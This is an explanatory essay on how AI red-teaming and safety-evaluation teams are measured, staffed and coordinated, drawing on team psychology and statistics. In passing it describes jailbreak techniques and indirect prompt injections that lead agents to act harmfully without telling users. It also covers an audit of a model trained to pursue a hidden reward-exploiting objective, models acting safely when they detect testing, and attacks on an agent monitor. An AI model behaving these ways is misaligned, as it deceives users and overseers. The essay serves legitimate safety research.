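# What makes AI safety and red-teaming teams perform well

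## AI testing teams and what counts as good performance

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission, to find out how it fails. Testers may try to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, leak private data or take an action its owner has forbidden. A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether a system has a dangerous ability or tendency. Developers and governments rely on both to judge whether a system is safe enough to release, so those judgments depend a good deal on how well the testers work together.

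Researchers have little direct evidence about what makes AI testing teams perform well, because almost no study has measured both how such a team works and how good its results are. Most of the evidence comes from organisational psychology, intelligence analysis and cyber-defence competitions. Interviews, incident reports and first-hand accounts from AI laboratories fill some of the gaps. To apply this evidence, a reader needs to know what AI testing teams do and what counts as doing it well.

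### What the teams do

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified computer systems. AI developers borrowed the term from cybersecurity, where a blue team defends or repairs the system that the red team attacks.

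The term "red teaming" has become less precise. In December 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop for testers from universities, government and industry. CSET (2025) reported that the participants knew of no settled best practice, and that the line between red teaming and capability elicitation (drawing out the most that a system can do) was unclear. For example, a team that wants to know whether a model can write a working computer virus is doing a safety evaluation, and may first switch off the model's refusals so that they don't hide the answer. A red team would leave the refusals on and try to get around them. The same people can do both jobs, and "testing team" is a convenient name for a group that does either.

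The work usually starts with a threat model, which describes the system, the people who might misuse it or be harmed, and what could go wrong. CSET compares this step to hiring people to break into a bank vault. A bank worried about cat burglars may give its red team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a smooth talker may provide personnel files. If the bank gives the team the wrong resources, the team fails to open the vault and the bank believes it is safer than it is.

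Next the team designs its tests. It can use a benchmark, which is a ready-made set of prompts, or build its own tests on a harness such as Inspect, a free software framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It also has to decide what counts as a failure. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, an account from the contractor Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) say teams should agree on this before testing starts, because the same code can protect a network or break into one. They score the user's request separately from the model's response, and they want cyber experts to judge whether what the model built is dangerous.

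Then the team runs the tests and judges the results, and the judging is a weak point. CSET looked at 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, and more than half of those that could run tests used another AI model as the judge. None explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not guarantee that the AI judges were reliable.

The team then reports its findings, and the report may contain a full log of every exchange or only a percentage. Majumdar and colleagues consider red teaming to be only for show unless the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused a new problem.

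### Who does the testing

AI developers do most testing themselves, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a *Frontier Red Team* that studies what AI systems can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous operation, and builds prototype defences. Contractors such as Scale AI test for paying clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture and two non-profits, SecureBio and METR, among the company's outside evaluators. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supply access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. Governments have their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

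The groups can be tiny. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The same month, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

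These teams are also hard to study from outside. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. They invited 16 practitioners from industry, but only three accepted, and 15 of the 22 interviewees were PhD students. The interviews are therefore a fair guide to how academic testers think, but a much weaker guide to the teams whose results decide whether a model is released.

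### What effectiveness means, and five ways to measure it

Team effectiveness here means how well a team's output serves the people who rely on it, and whether the team can keep producing it. Engineers rely on a testing team to tell them what to fix, executives rely on it to tell them what they would be releasing, and the public relies on it to catch problems the developer would rather not see. A team that doubles its findings in one quarter but loses half its members in the next has not performed well by this definition. Majumdar and colleagues note that constant exposure to harmful content and hostile thinking can hurt testers psychologically and lower their productivity.

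There is no accepted way to score how well an AI testing team performs. The CSET workshop report describes grounds for claiming that one system was red-teamed better than another as extremely valuable to have. There are at least five candidate measures, and each fails in at least one case.

The obvious measure of a testing team's performance is the number of failures it finds, but that number depends at least as much on the system as on the team. Oathout and colleagues report results on 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) produced a violation on 44% of them, or about 800, while the two best closed models each did so on under 1%, or fewer than 20. That gap reflects differences between the models rather than in the testers' skill. Similarly, a team that finds no failures may have tested a safe system or may be a poor team. Software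 engineers ran into this problem decades ago with inspections, in which people read a document to look for defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) points out that a high count suggests a poor document and a low count a poor inspection. It adds that if managers set a minimum count, inspectors may be tempted to stop once they reach it.

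Counts of successful attacks can also be wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming program that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks, meaning attacks that get a model past its safeguards. Most were refusals that the automatic scorer had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. *Agentic Security* estimates that simple scorers like this flag about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless replies. At those rates, if a team makes 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed, the scorer flags 45 of the successes and 285 of the 950 harmless replies. The team then reports 330 successes, of which about 14% are real.

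Even when teams report their counts honestly, the counts may not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that "attack success rate" means different things in different studies. Some studies try each attack once, while others try it many times and keep the best result. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try will work at least once in 50 independent tries about 40% of the time, so the reported rate can be much higher even though the system is no weaker.

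Weighting failures by severity helps a bit, since one usable route to a weapon matters more than a hundred rude replies. But severity often depends on factors outside the test. How much a model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's skill, how they use the model and the network they attack, and CSET notes that testing the model alone leaves out the network. A team could therefore give its top severity rating to attack code that ordinary defences would stop. Even with weighting, an excellent team could score poorly because the system it tested was sound and had no severe failures to find.

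Coverage, the share of possible failures that a team has looked for, gives credit for searching even where nothing turned up. This matters because, as *STAR* (2024) describes, testers left to themselves gravitate towards familiar or easy attacks, which produces clusters of near-identical findings and leaves gaps elsewhere, and rewards for easily recognised harms make the problem worse. But coverage can only be measured against a list that somebody has drawn up. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories the attacks set off. One shallow hit in each would earn a full score, and missing a seventh category that nobody had thought of would not lower it. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 concentrated on single prompts. Someone working that way could cover every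 topic and still miss every harm that builds up over a long conversation.

A team can also be judged by whether its stated conclusion was true, which is probably closest to what a reader of its report wants to know. But a team can do well on this measure by claiming almost nothing. "We sent 520 prompts and saw no harmful reply" can be accurate and of little help to anyone. A team that calls every model safe will also be right about every safe model. And the truth is seldom known when the report comes out, except in exercises such as the auditing game, in which the organisers plant the flaw.

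Finally, tests are supposed to inform decisions, and some have changed a release. But other people make those decisions, so a team's effect on them partly reflects the organisation around it. Executives can ignore an excellent report, and a false alarm can delay a harmless product for a month.

These measures have different weaknesses. The number and severity of failures found are a poor guide to a team's performance when the system it tests is sound. Coverage and the accuracy of the team's conclusion are most useful in that case. The best choice of measure depends on what the team was asked to show.

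### Showing a failure and supporting its absence

One successful attack is enough to show that a system can fail in a particular way, provided the team can reproduce it and a competent judge confirms that it is what it appears to be. If a tester gets instructions for a nerve agent and a chemist confirms that they would work, a thousand earlier failed attempts don't change that conclusion. But one success doesn't show how often the failure happens.

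Someone may instead want to know that the system is free of the failure, but no number of failed attacks can show this, because the next one might work. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence failed attacks provide. If a team sends 520 independent prompts and the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of getting no harmful replies is (1 − p)^520. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.57%, or about one in 174, so a team that gets no harmful replies can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.57%. This is real but modest evidence, since a chatbot that answered a million such prompts could still give 5,700 harmful replies without exceeding that bound. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the team would still have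 a 59% chance of seeing no harmful replies in 520 prompts, and would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

The bound also holds only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the attack prompts were clearly different. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets resemble what real attackers send.

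For rare and catastrophic failures, sending more prompts soon becomes hopeless, and a better team can help more. Kaur treats a whole expert campaign as one trial, since an expert who sends a hundred probes and adapts each to the last reply has not run a hundred independent tests. The strength of the evidence depends on how often such a campaign would succeed against an unsafe system and how often it would report success against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a campaign would fail 10% of the time against an unsafe system and 90% of the time against an acceptable one. After a failed campaign, someone who started at even odds should therefore put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%. With rates of 90% and 85%, the same result would only lower that chance from 50% to 40%. Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

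A developer could measure the 90% figure by having the team attack a model already known to have the dangerous ability, which scientists call a positive control. If the same people, using the same methods, reliably break the control, their failure against the new model is some evidence that it lacks the ability. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports such a rate. The method will also overstate the team's sensitivity if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves safely as a result.

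Finding one failure and giving evidence that a system is safe probably reward different habits. People looking for one failure can follow hunches, drop a dull line of attack, keep poor notes and still succeed. If finding nothing is to count as evidence of safety, they need a plan fixed in advance, a known hit rate and a full record of what they tried. A trait that helps a team find failures, such as freedom to improvise, may therefore do nothing to make its null results more convincing.

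### Estimating what nobody found

When two teams test the same system, the overlap between their findings can also be used to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then trapping again. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is small. Software engineers began using this method, called capture-recapture, for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

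Say team A finds 40 faults, team B finds 30, and 20 faults are on both lists. Team B found 20 of team A's 40, which is half. If B finds half of all faults, then its 30 are half of the total, and the total is 60. As a formula:

estimated total = (A's faults × B's faults) ÷ faults in common = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different faults, so about 10 are still out there.

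The calculation assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that B is no more likely to find a fault A found than one A missed. These assumptions fail when the teams think alike. Suppose the system has 120 faults, but both teams learned the same techniques, which can reach only 60 of them. Within those 60, the teams do as before: A finds 40, B finds 30, and 20 of the faults are found by both. The estimate is still 60, half the true number, and no one could detect the error from the counts alone. In general, shared habits increase the overlap, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

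Specialisation inflates the estimate instead. If A tests mostly for privacy leaks and B mostly for weapons advice, they may find only five faults in common, and the formula gives 240. Epidemiologists encounter both errors when they use the method to count cases of disease from overlapping records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because researchers cannot tell from two alone whether the sources depend on each other.

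Briand and colleagues tried several versions of the method on inspections by NASA software professionals, using documents with known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates. An alternative is to plant known faults and count how many a team finds, but Briand and colleagues cite an objection that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones.

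With AI systems, it is often unclear whether two successful prompts reveal one fault or two. A looser definition of a fault makes the teams' lists overlap more, so the teams have to agree on a rule before they compare lists. If the two teams think alike, it is safest to treat the 60 as a minimum.

### Reading the research on teams

Psychologists who study teams mostly report correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two variables move together. At 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at 1 the data points lie exactly on a rising line. In research on teams, a correlation of 0.30 between some feature of a team and its performance is a respectable result.

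Squaring r gives the share of the variance in performance between teams that is associated with the feature. For r = 0.30, this is 0.09, or 9%. The other 91% reflects other factors, including luck and poor measurement.

Suppose a feature of teams correlates with performance at r = 0.30. Of 100 teams, 50 will be above the median on that feature, and about 30 of those will also be above the median on performance, compared with about 25 if the two were unrelated. For normally distributed measures, the exact chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which comes to 53% for r = 0.10, 60% for r = 0.30 and 67% for r = 0.50. Odds of 60 to 40 are useful to a manager who can choose among hundreds of teams, but not much use for judging one particular team.

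A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Many meta-analyses also correct for measurement error and report the result as ρ, because questionnaires and performance ratings are both noisy, and noise makes a real relation look weaker. The usual correction divides the observed correlation, r, by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 would mean no noise. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, an r of 0.30 becomes a ρ of about 0.40. Both numbers are legitimate, but ρ estimates what the correlation would be with perfect measures, so comparing one study's ρ with another's r makes the first look stronger than it is.

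An average can also hide differences between studies. If the effect is 0.50 in half the studies and 0.10 in the other half, the average is 0.30, which matches none of them. Researchers then look for a moderator, a condition such as the kind of task that makes the effect stronger or weaker. For AI testing teams, the moderator may matter more than the average because the pooled studies will mostly be of people doing other kinds of work.

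None of this shows what causes what. In a typical survey, team members rate how their team works and how well it performs in one sitting, so someone in a good mood, or fond of their colleagues, will rate both higher. Good performance may also raise the ratings of teamwork, since a team that has just found a serious flaw is likely to say that its members communicate well. A generous budget or a good manager may improve both. Even objective counts can mislead, as error reports in hospital units did, where a higher count could mean that staff were more open about mistakes. Pooling surveys does not solve these problems, because averaging a hundred surveys with the same bias gives a precise estimate of the biased result.

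Researchers can get stronger evidence that a feature of a team improves its performance by using scores from outsiders who have not seen the questionnaire. They can also measure the feature months before the performance, which makes it less likely that the performance influenced the feature, though the team's budget or manager could still explain both. The best design is to change the feature in some randomly chosen teams and leave it unchanged in the rest.

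## Technical skill and the mix of expertise

Managers can probably change a testing team's skill more directly than any of its other features, since they decide whom to hire. But people use the word "skill" for at least four different things in this work, and a tester can be strong in one and weak in another.

### Four kinds of skill

General ability is how well someone does across many kinds of mental task, which intelligence tests try to measure. Attack technique is skill at making a system misbehave, including both conventional hacking and jailbreaks. Knowledge of the harm means knowing the subject of the test, such as virology, fraud or how adults groom children online. Knowledge of how models are built includes how developers train them and how to interpret their internal workings.

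Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, and its cases call for quite different skills. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing service with an outdated software component that let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a doctored video file. A good conventional hacker might have found this without knowing how a language model works. In another case, a model usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the testers wrote them on top of an image. Finding this weakness took knowledge of attack techniques but no mathematics. The team found that simple tricks often work as well as methods that compute an attack from the model's internals.

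Some tests hardly require testers to attack the model. To see how a chatbot treats people in distress, the testers played users who had lost a loved one or talked of harming themselves. Replies are easy to get, but it is hard to judge whether they would hurt such a person, so the team was writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

Knowledge of the harm helps a team choose what to test and judge the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges worked well for spotting hate speech or sexual content but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. In several operations, their team had to call in specialists. A skilled jailbreaker could get a model to write ten pages of instructions for growing a pathogen and have no idea whether they would work. If the developer has switched off the model's refusals for a safety evaluation,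 there is little left to jailbreak, and a biologist's expertise matters even more.

Knowing how models are built can save a team from pointless work. For example, small models often can't read base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, so there is little point in using it to hide a request. A larger model may decode the request and follow it. This knowledge matters most when a team is trying to find out whether training has given a model a hidden aim. General ability has no separate test, but it presumably helps people learn the other three.

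Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own team, and they give no figures for how many specialists it used or how much they caught that others missed. Their account is good evidence that such cases occur, but we can infer little from it about how often.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 players who spent 24 hours solving security puzzles with help from an AI assistant at a university hacking competition. The players rated their own security knowledge and reported their AI experience, and those high on both scored best. Among players with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% still reached middling or high scores. Among players with little of either, 85% solved at most one puzzle. Only three players knew a fair amount about security but had little AI experience, and two of them solved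 at most one puzzle.

This is weak evidence that skill with AI matters more than knowing the subject. Three players are very few, and Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security puzzles a player had already solved with AI, which partly reflects practice at security. The players also used AI as a tool, whereas a red team attacks it.

### Members' ability and the team's results

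The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) cites two estimates of the correlation between the average general ability of a team's members and the team's performance, ρ = 0.29 (Devine and Philips, 2001) and ρ = 0.40 (Stewart, 2006). A team with above-median ability would have a 59% chance of performing above the median under the first estimate and a 63% chance under the second. Both estimates correct for measurement error, so a manager working from real test scores should expect slightly lower chances. Neither estimate includes AI testing teams.

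An experiment that controlled who was in each group gives stronger evidence than these correlations. In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (2023), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues first had 1,200 people work alone on a puzzle about assigning students to rooms. Each student valued some rooms more than others, and the assignments had to follow rules such as keeping two particular students apart. The participants also took a test of social perceptiveness, in which they named emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The researchers then formed groups of three with chosen levels of skill and perceptiveness, and compared how 196 of these groups did on new versions of the puzzle.

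Groups with higher average skill scored higher. This effect was more than twice as large as the effect of a spread in skill levels and three times as large as the effect of social perceptiveness. Mixing people who approached the puzzle in different ways had no detectable effect. Average skill was also about five times as important as the spread of skill, and nearly 12 times as important as perceptiveness, for predicting the scores of groups held back from the analysis. The best model accounted for only 45% of the variation between groups.

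This experiment measured skill on the same kind of puzzle that the groups later solved, so the test was as favorable to skill as possible. A laboratory could similarly ask candidates to attack a model whose weaknesses it already knows. It would probably learn more from this than from an intelligence test or a list of past jobs. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer earlier competitions, and seven of those eight reported at least a fair knowledge of the subject. Requiring a long record of competitions would have excluded most of the ten.

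However, more talent isn't always better. The National Research Council cites a study of basketball and football in which the teams with the highest share of top players did worse than teams with a more moderate share. I expect this problem to be milder for testers who attack a model separately and pool their findings, because they depend on each other much less than players do during a game. Expertise can still go to waste, though, if nobody plans how to use it.

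### The dispute over collective intelligence

Woolley and colleagues (2010) argued in *Science* that the ability of individual members matters less than it seems. According to the National Research Council, they ran two studies in which nearly 700 people worked in small groups on a variety of tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. Psychologists infer general intelligence in individuals from the same pattern, so Woolley and colleagues called the common factor collective intelligence. It was not strongly related to the average intelligence of a group's members. It was higher in groups that had more women, and in those whose members were more socially perceptive and took more equal turns in discussion.

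If this is right, a laboratory that hires the cleverest applicants is selecting for the wrong thing. Riedl, Kim and colleagues later pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They again found a common factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill did.

Other researchers dispute both parts of the claim. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) re-examined published data and found little support for a single factor. In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found group differences that held across tasks, but the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of them. Neither equal turn-taking nor the number of women improved group performance.

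The two sides may disagree partly because they were trying to predict different things. Woolley and Riedl wanted to predict how a group would do across many short, unrelated tasks. Almaatouq and colleagues wanted to predict results on one kind of task, and they already knew how good each member was at it. An AI testing team does related work for months, so it seems closer to the second case. This suggests choosing people mainly on demonstrated skill, and preferring the more perceptive of two equally skilled candidates. The dispute matters more for a team that has to move between very different jobs.

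### How much attackers differ

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes an early red-teaming exercise at Anthropic in which about 15% of the participants made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. This finding gave rise to the idea that a few people do most of the useful work, but it mostly reflects persistence because it counts attempts. The researchers also estimated each person's effectiveness from the most harmful replies that person drew out, which is a better guide to skill.

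A much newer competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), recorded successes as well as attempts. It invited the public to hide instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attacker had to get the agent to do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, not mention it to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The top 50 participants (11%) accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

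Similar success rates suggest that much of the gap in successes between the top 50 people and everyone else comes from persistence rather than skill. If the 50 people with the most successes also made the most attempts, they succeeded in about 3.2% of their attempts, as did everyone else. But they made about 4,800 attempts each, while the others averaged about 80. The same people may not have led on both counts, and the best attackers may have spent more time on the hardest models, so equal success rates don't prove equal skill.

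What people broke and how widely their attacks worked show skill more clearly than a count of their successes. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in several scenarios, and in four of the five, every attack came from a single person. Attacks in the largest family told the agent it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In a simple count, their inventor would have 63 successes, the same as someone who had found 63 narrow tricks.

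Successful attacks also vary in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest of the 13 models to break, and attacks that had worked on it succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A laboratory recruiting from competitions would therefore do better to ask which models a candidate broke, and whether the attacks worked on other models, than to rely on leaderboard rank.

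Contributions can be just as uneven in small teams. In the hacking competition, one member of a three-person team earned 60% of its points. That member had entered at most one earlier competition but reported the highest security knowledge among the leading scorers. If that person left, the team's average skill would be a poor measure of the loss. Competition entrants probably vary more in skill than the staff of a laboratory that has already selected for talent.

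### Access and skill in the auditing exercise

The best-known attempt to compare AI testing teams on a problem with a known answer is the blind auditing exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a model about invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The resulting model aimed for answers that reward models would supposedly score highly, whether or not the user wanted them. One invented flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

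Four teams then examined the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

Access may well have made the difference, but each team had different members, and only one team had restricted access. Even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail because its members were weaker or unlucky, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with restricted access.

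Access and skill also depend on each other. The successful teams attacked the model through conversation, searched its training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that a person can try to interpret. A team needs the model's weights to use a sparse autoencoder, but gains little from them if nobody on the team has used one before. Access to training data may instead lower the skill required, since anybody who can search text might find documents about reward models. To separate the effects of access and skill, researchers would need to give each team several models with different planted objectives and randomly choose which ones it could examine fully.

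### When different backgrounds widen the search

Having different kinds of expert on a team has a small measured benefit on average. The National Research Council reports a meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues (2011) in which teams drawn from several professions or departments performed slightly better (ρ = 0.11). The link was somewhat stronger for innovation or creativity (ρ = 0.18). Finding new attacks is probably closer to creative work than to routine work, but even a correlation of 0.18 corresponds to only about 3% of the variation between teams.

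This average includes many teams whose members' backgrounds had little bearing on the job, so it makes more sense to ask when a difference in background changes what people look for. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) tested this in an intelligence analysis exercise. Some people worked alone, some in groups with mixed viewpoints and prior knowledge, and some in groups whose members started out alike. All used software that made them weigh competing explanations. The researchers measured anchoring, which is sticking too closely to a first impression, and confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence for what one already believes.

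Bias fell substantially in the mixed groups, but it also fell among people working alone. It grew in the groups of similar people, although they had started with about as much bias as everyone else. So the experiment is better evidence that like-minded groups increase bias than that mixed groups have a special advantage. If a laboratory can't find people with different views, it may be better to have its testers work separately before they compare findings.

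The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest how a shared background might narrow AI testing. All 22 interviewees had trained in computer science. Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and cared about how much of it they covered and how often attacks succeeded. The other two came from language research and saw the job as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself. Both studied conversations with several turns, while only one of the 20 did. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that people test for the kind of failure their field taught them to recognise.

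In the meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues, racial and gender diversity had small negative links with team performance (ρ = −0.13 and −0.09). An earlier meta-analysis by Joshi and Roh (2009) found that gender diversity was linked to worse performance in male-dominated occupations and better performance in balanced ones, so the setting seems to matter at least as much as the mix. Both meta-analyses cover team performance at work in general, so they don't show whether a tester's own experience helps with a test about people like them.

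*STAR* comes closer to that question, because its designers matched the people who judged a model's replies to the groups the replies were about. Members of those groups were more likely than outsiders to judge that a reply had broken the rules. They may have noticed real harms that outsiders missed, or they may have had a lower threshold for calling a reply a violation, and there is no outside standard to settle which. The result concerns judging replies, so it doesn't show that matched testers find more attacks.

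Culture raises a similar problem. When Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the refusals the models had learned in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testing for another country may require redefining harm as well as translating the test. A tester who knows only the language could miss an insult that a local would understand.

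Mixed teams are also harder to run. The National Research Council describes a study of more than 500 research groups in which larger groups published more, but each extra member added less when the group spanned more disciplines or institutions. A testing team should therefore have a reason for each kind of expert it adds, and the best reason is that the expert can find or recognise a type of failure that nobody on the team currently can.

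### What another tester adds

A simple formula gives a first idea of how large a team should be. Suppose each tester has the same chance p of finding any given fault, and the testers work independently. One tester misses a fault with probability 1 − p, and n testers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of faults that at least one of them finds is therefore

share found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

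Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer reported in the 1990s that a single user in a usability test reveals, on average, about 31% of the problems in a design. At that rate, five users would find 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, of the problems. The popular advice that five users are enough comes from this calculation. The fifth user adds about seven percentage points, and going from five to ten adds another 13.

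But the formula treats all faults as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half the faults are easy and half are hard, and that each tester has a 60% chance of finding any given easy fault and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one. The average is still 31%, but five testers would find 99% of the easy faults and about 10% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. Reaching 84% would take 58 testers. In general, if faults differ in difficulty, using the average p in the formula overstates the share of faults that a team of two or more will find.

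Shared blind spots have a similar effect. Suppose that 40% of the faults require a technique that none of the testers knows, and that each tester finds about 52% of the rest, which is again an average of 31% of all faults. The team can never find more than 60% of the faults, however many such testers it hires.

| Testers | All faults equally hard | Half easy, half hard | 40% beyond everyone's reach |
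|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 44% | 46% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 59% | 60% |

A single tester's results look the same in all three columns, so a manager can't tell from one person's hit rate which situation the team is in.

The last column also shows when an outsider is worth hiring. Four similar testers find about 57% of the faults, and adding a fifth similar tester raises that by less than two percentage points. If the fifth is instead a specialist who can find none of the faults the others look for, but has a 31% chance of finding each of those beyond their reach, the total rises by 12 percentage points. Ranking candidates by how many faults they find alone would put this specialist last, because 12% of all the faults is far fewer than any of the others find.

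Dziemian and colleagues found that successes in a competition kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end. This doesn't necessarily contradict diminishing returns, because they counted successful attacks, while the formula counts different faults. There were at most 533 pairings of a scenario with a model, so 8,648 successes means that attackers broke the average pairing at least 16 times. In 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, despite about 12,000 attempts.

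Attacks are also much easier to reuse than to invent. In a larger competition in 2025, almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks, of which over 62,000, or roughly 3%, succeeded. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, then tried 4,700 strong attacks from the competition on 19 models. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one try per scenario, and most did so in nearly 100% after ten. A script can repeat attacks that are already known, so a team needs people mainly to find new ones.

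When testers work separately, a manager can check how much their lists of problems overlap to get some idea of what another tester would add. If the newest member's list mostly repeats the others', hiring someone similar is unlikely to help much, but trying a tester with a different background may show whether the team shares a blind spot.

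## Roles, planning and communication

A laboratory with good testers still needs someone to decide who tests what, and the testers need to tell each other what they find. Coordination means arranging this work so that someone capable does each task in time for whoever needs the result.

A team can be well coordinated without talking much. For example, two testers can split a list of attacks on Monday and compare results on Friday without speaking in between. More talk doesn't always prevent duplicated work, since six testers may talk all day and still discover on Friday that three of them tried the same attack. Talking also takes time away from testing. The National Academies' *Collaboration*, a chapter on US intelligence analysts, argues that groups do best with a moderate amount of collaboration, because the effort of working together eventually outweighs the benefits. The chapter doesn't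 say how much is too much, and that probably depends on the task.

### What only one member knows

In meetings, teams often overlook information that only one member has and concentrate on what everyone already knows, as Hackman (2011) points out in *Collaborative Intelligence*, a book about intelligence teams. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the classic experiment on this in 1985. Psychologists now call a problem a "hidden profile" when the right answer appears only if members combine what each of them knows separately.

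Suppose four testers meet to decide whether a chatbot would help someone write a computer virus. All four know three reassuring facts: the model refused every prompt in a standard benchmark, the previous version did too, and the developer has since added a filter. Each tester also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. One got past the filter by writing in Portuguese, another saw refusals weaken in a long conversation, a third noticed that the automatic scorer had missed some harmful replies, and the fourth got working code by asking for it in small pieces. Each tester therefore has three reasons to think the model is safe and only one to doubt it, even though the group as a whole has four reasons for doubt and three for reassurance.

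Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. The chance that at least one of the four mentions a shared fact is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, while a fact that only one tester knows has a 30% chance of coming up. On average, the group will hear 2.3 reassuring facts and 1.2 worrying ones. The chance that all four worrying facts come up is under 1%. This happens because more people can mention a shared fact, even when nobody is afraid to speak or trying to hide anything.

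A longer meeting helps only somewhat. If the chance of mentioning a fact doubles to 60%, the group hears on average 2.9 reassuring facts and 2.4 worrying ones, so the model still seems safer than it should. It would be quicker to have each tester write down every result that counts against the model before the meeting. The group would then have all four worrying facts within a few minutes.

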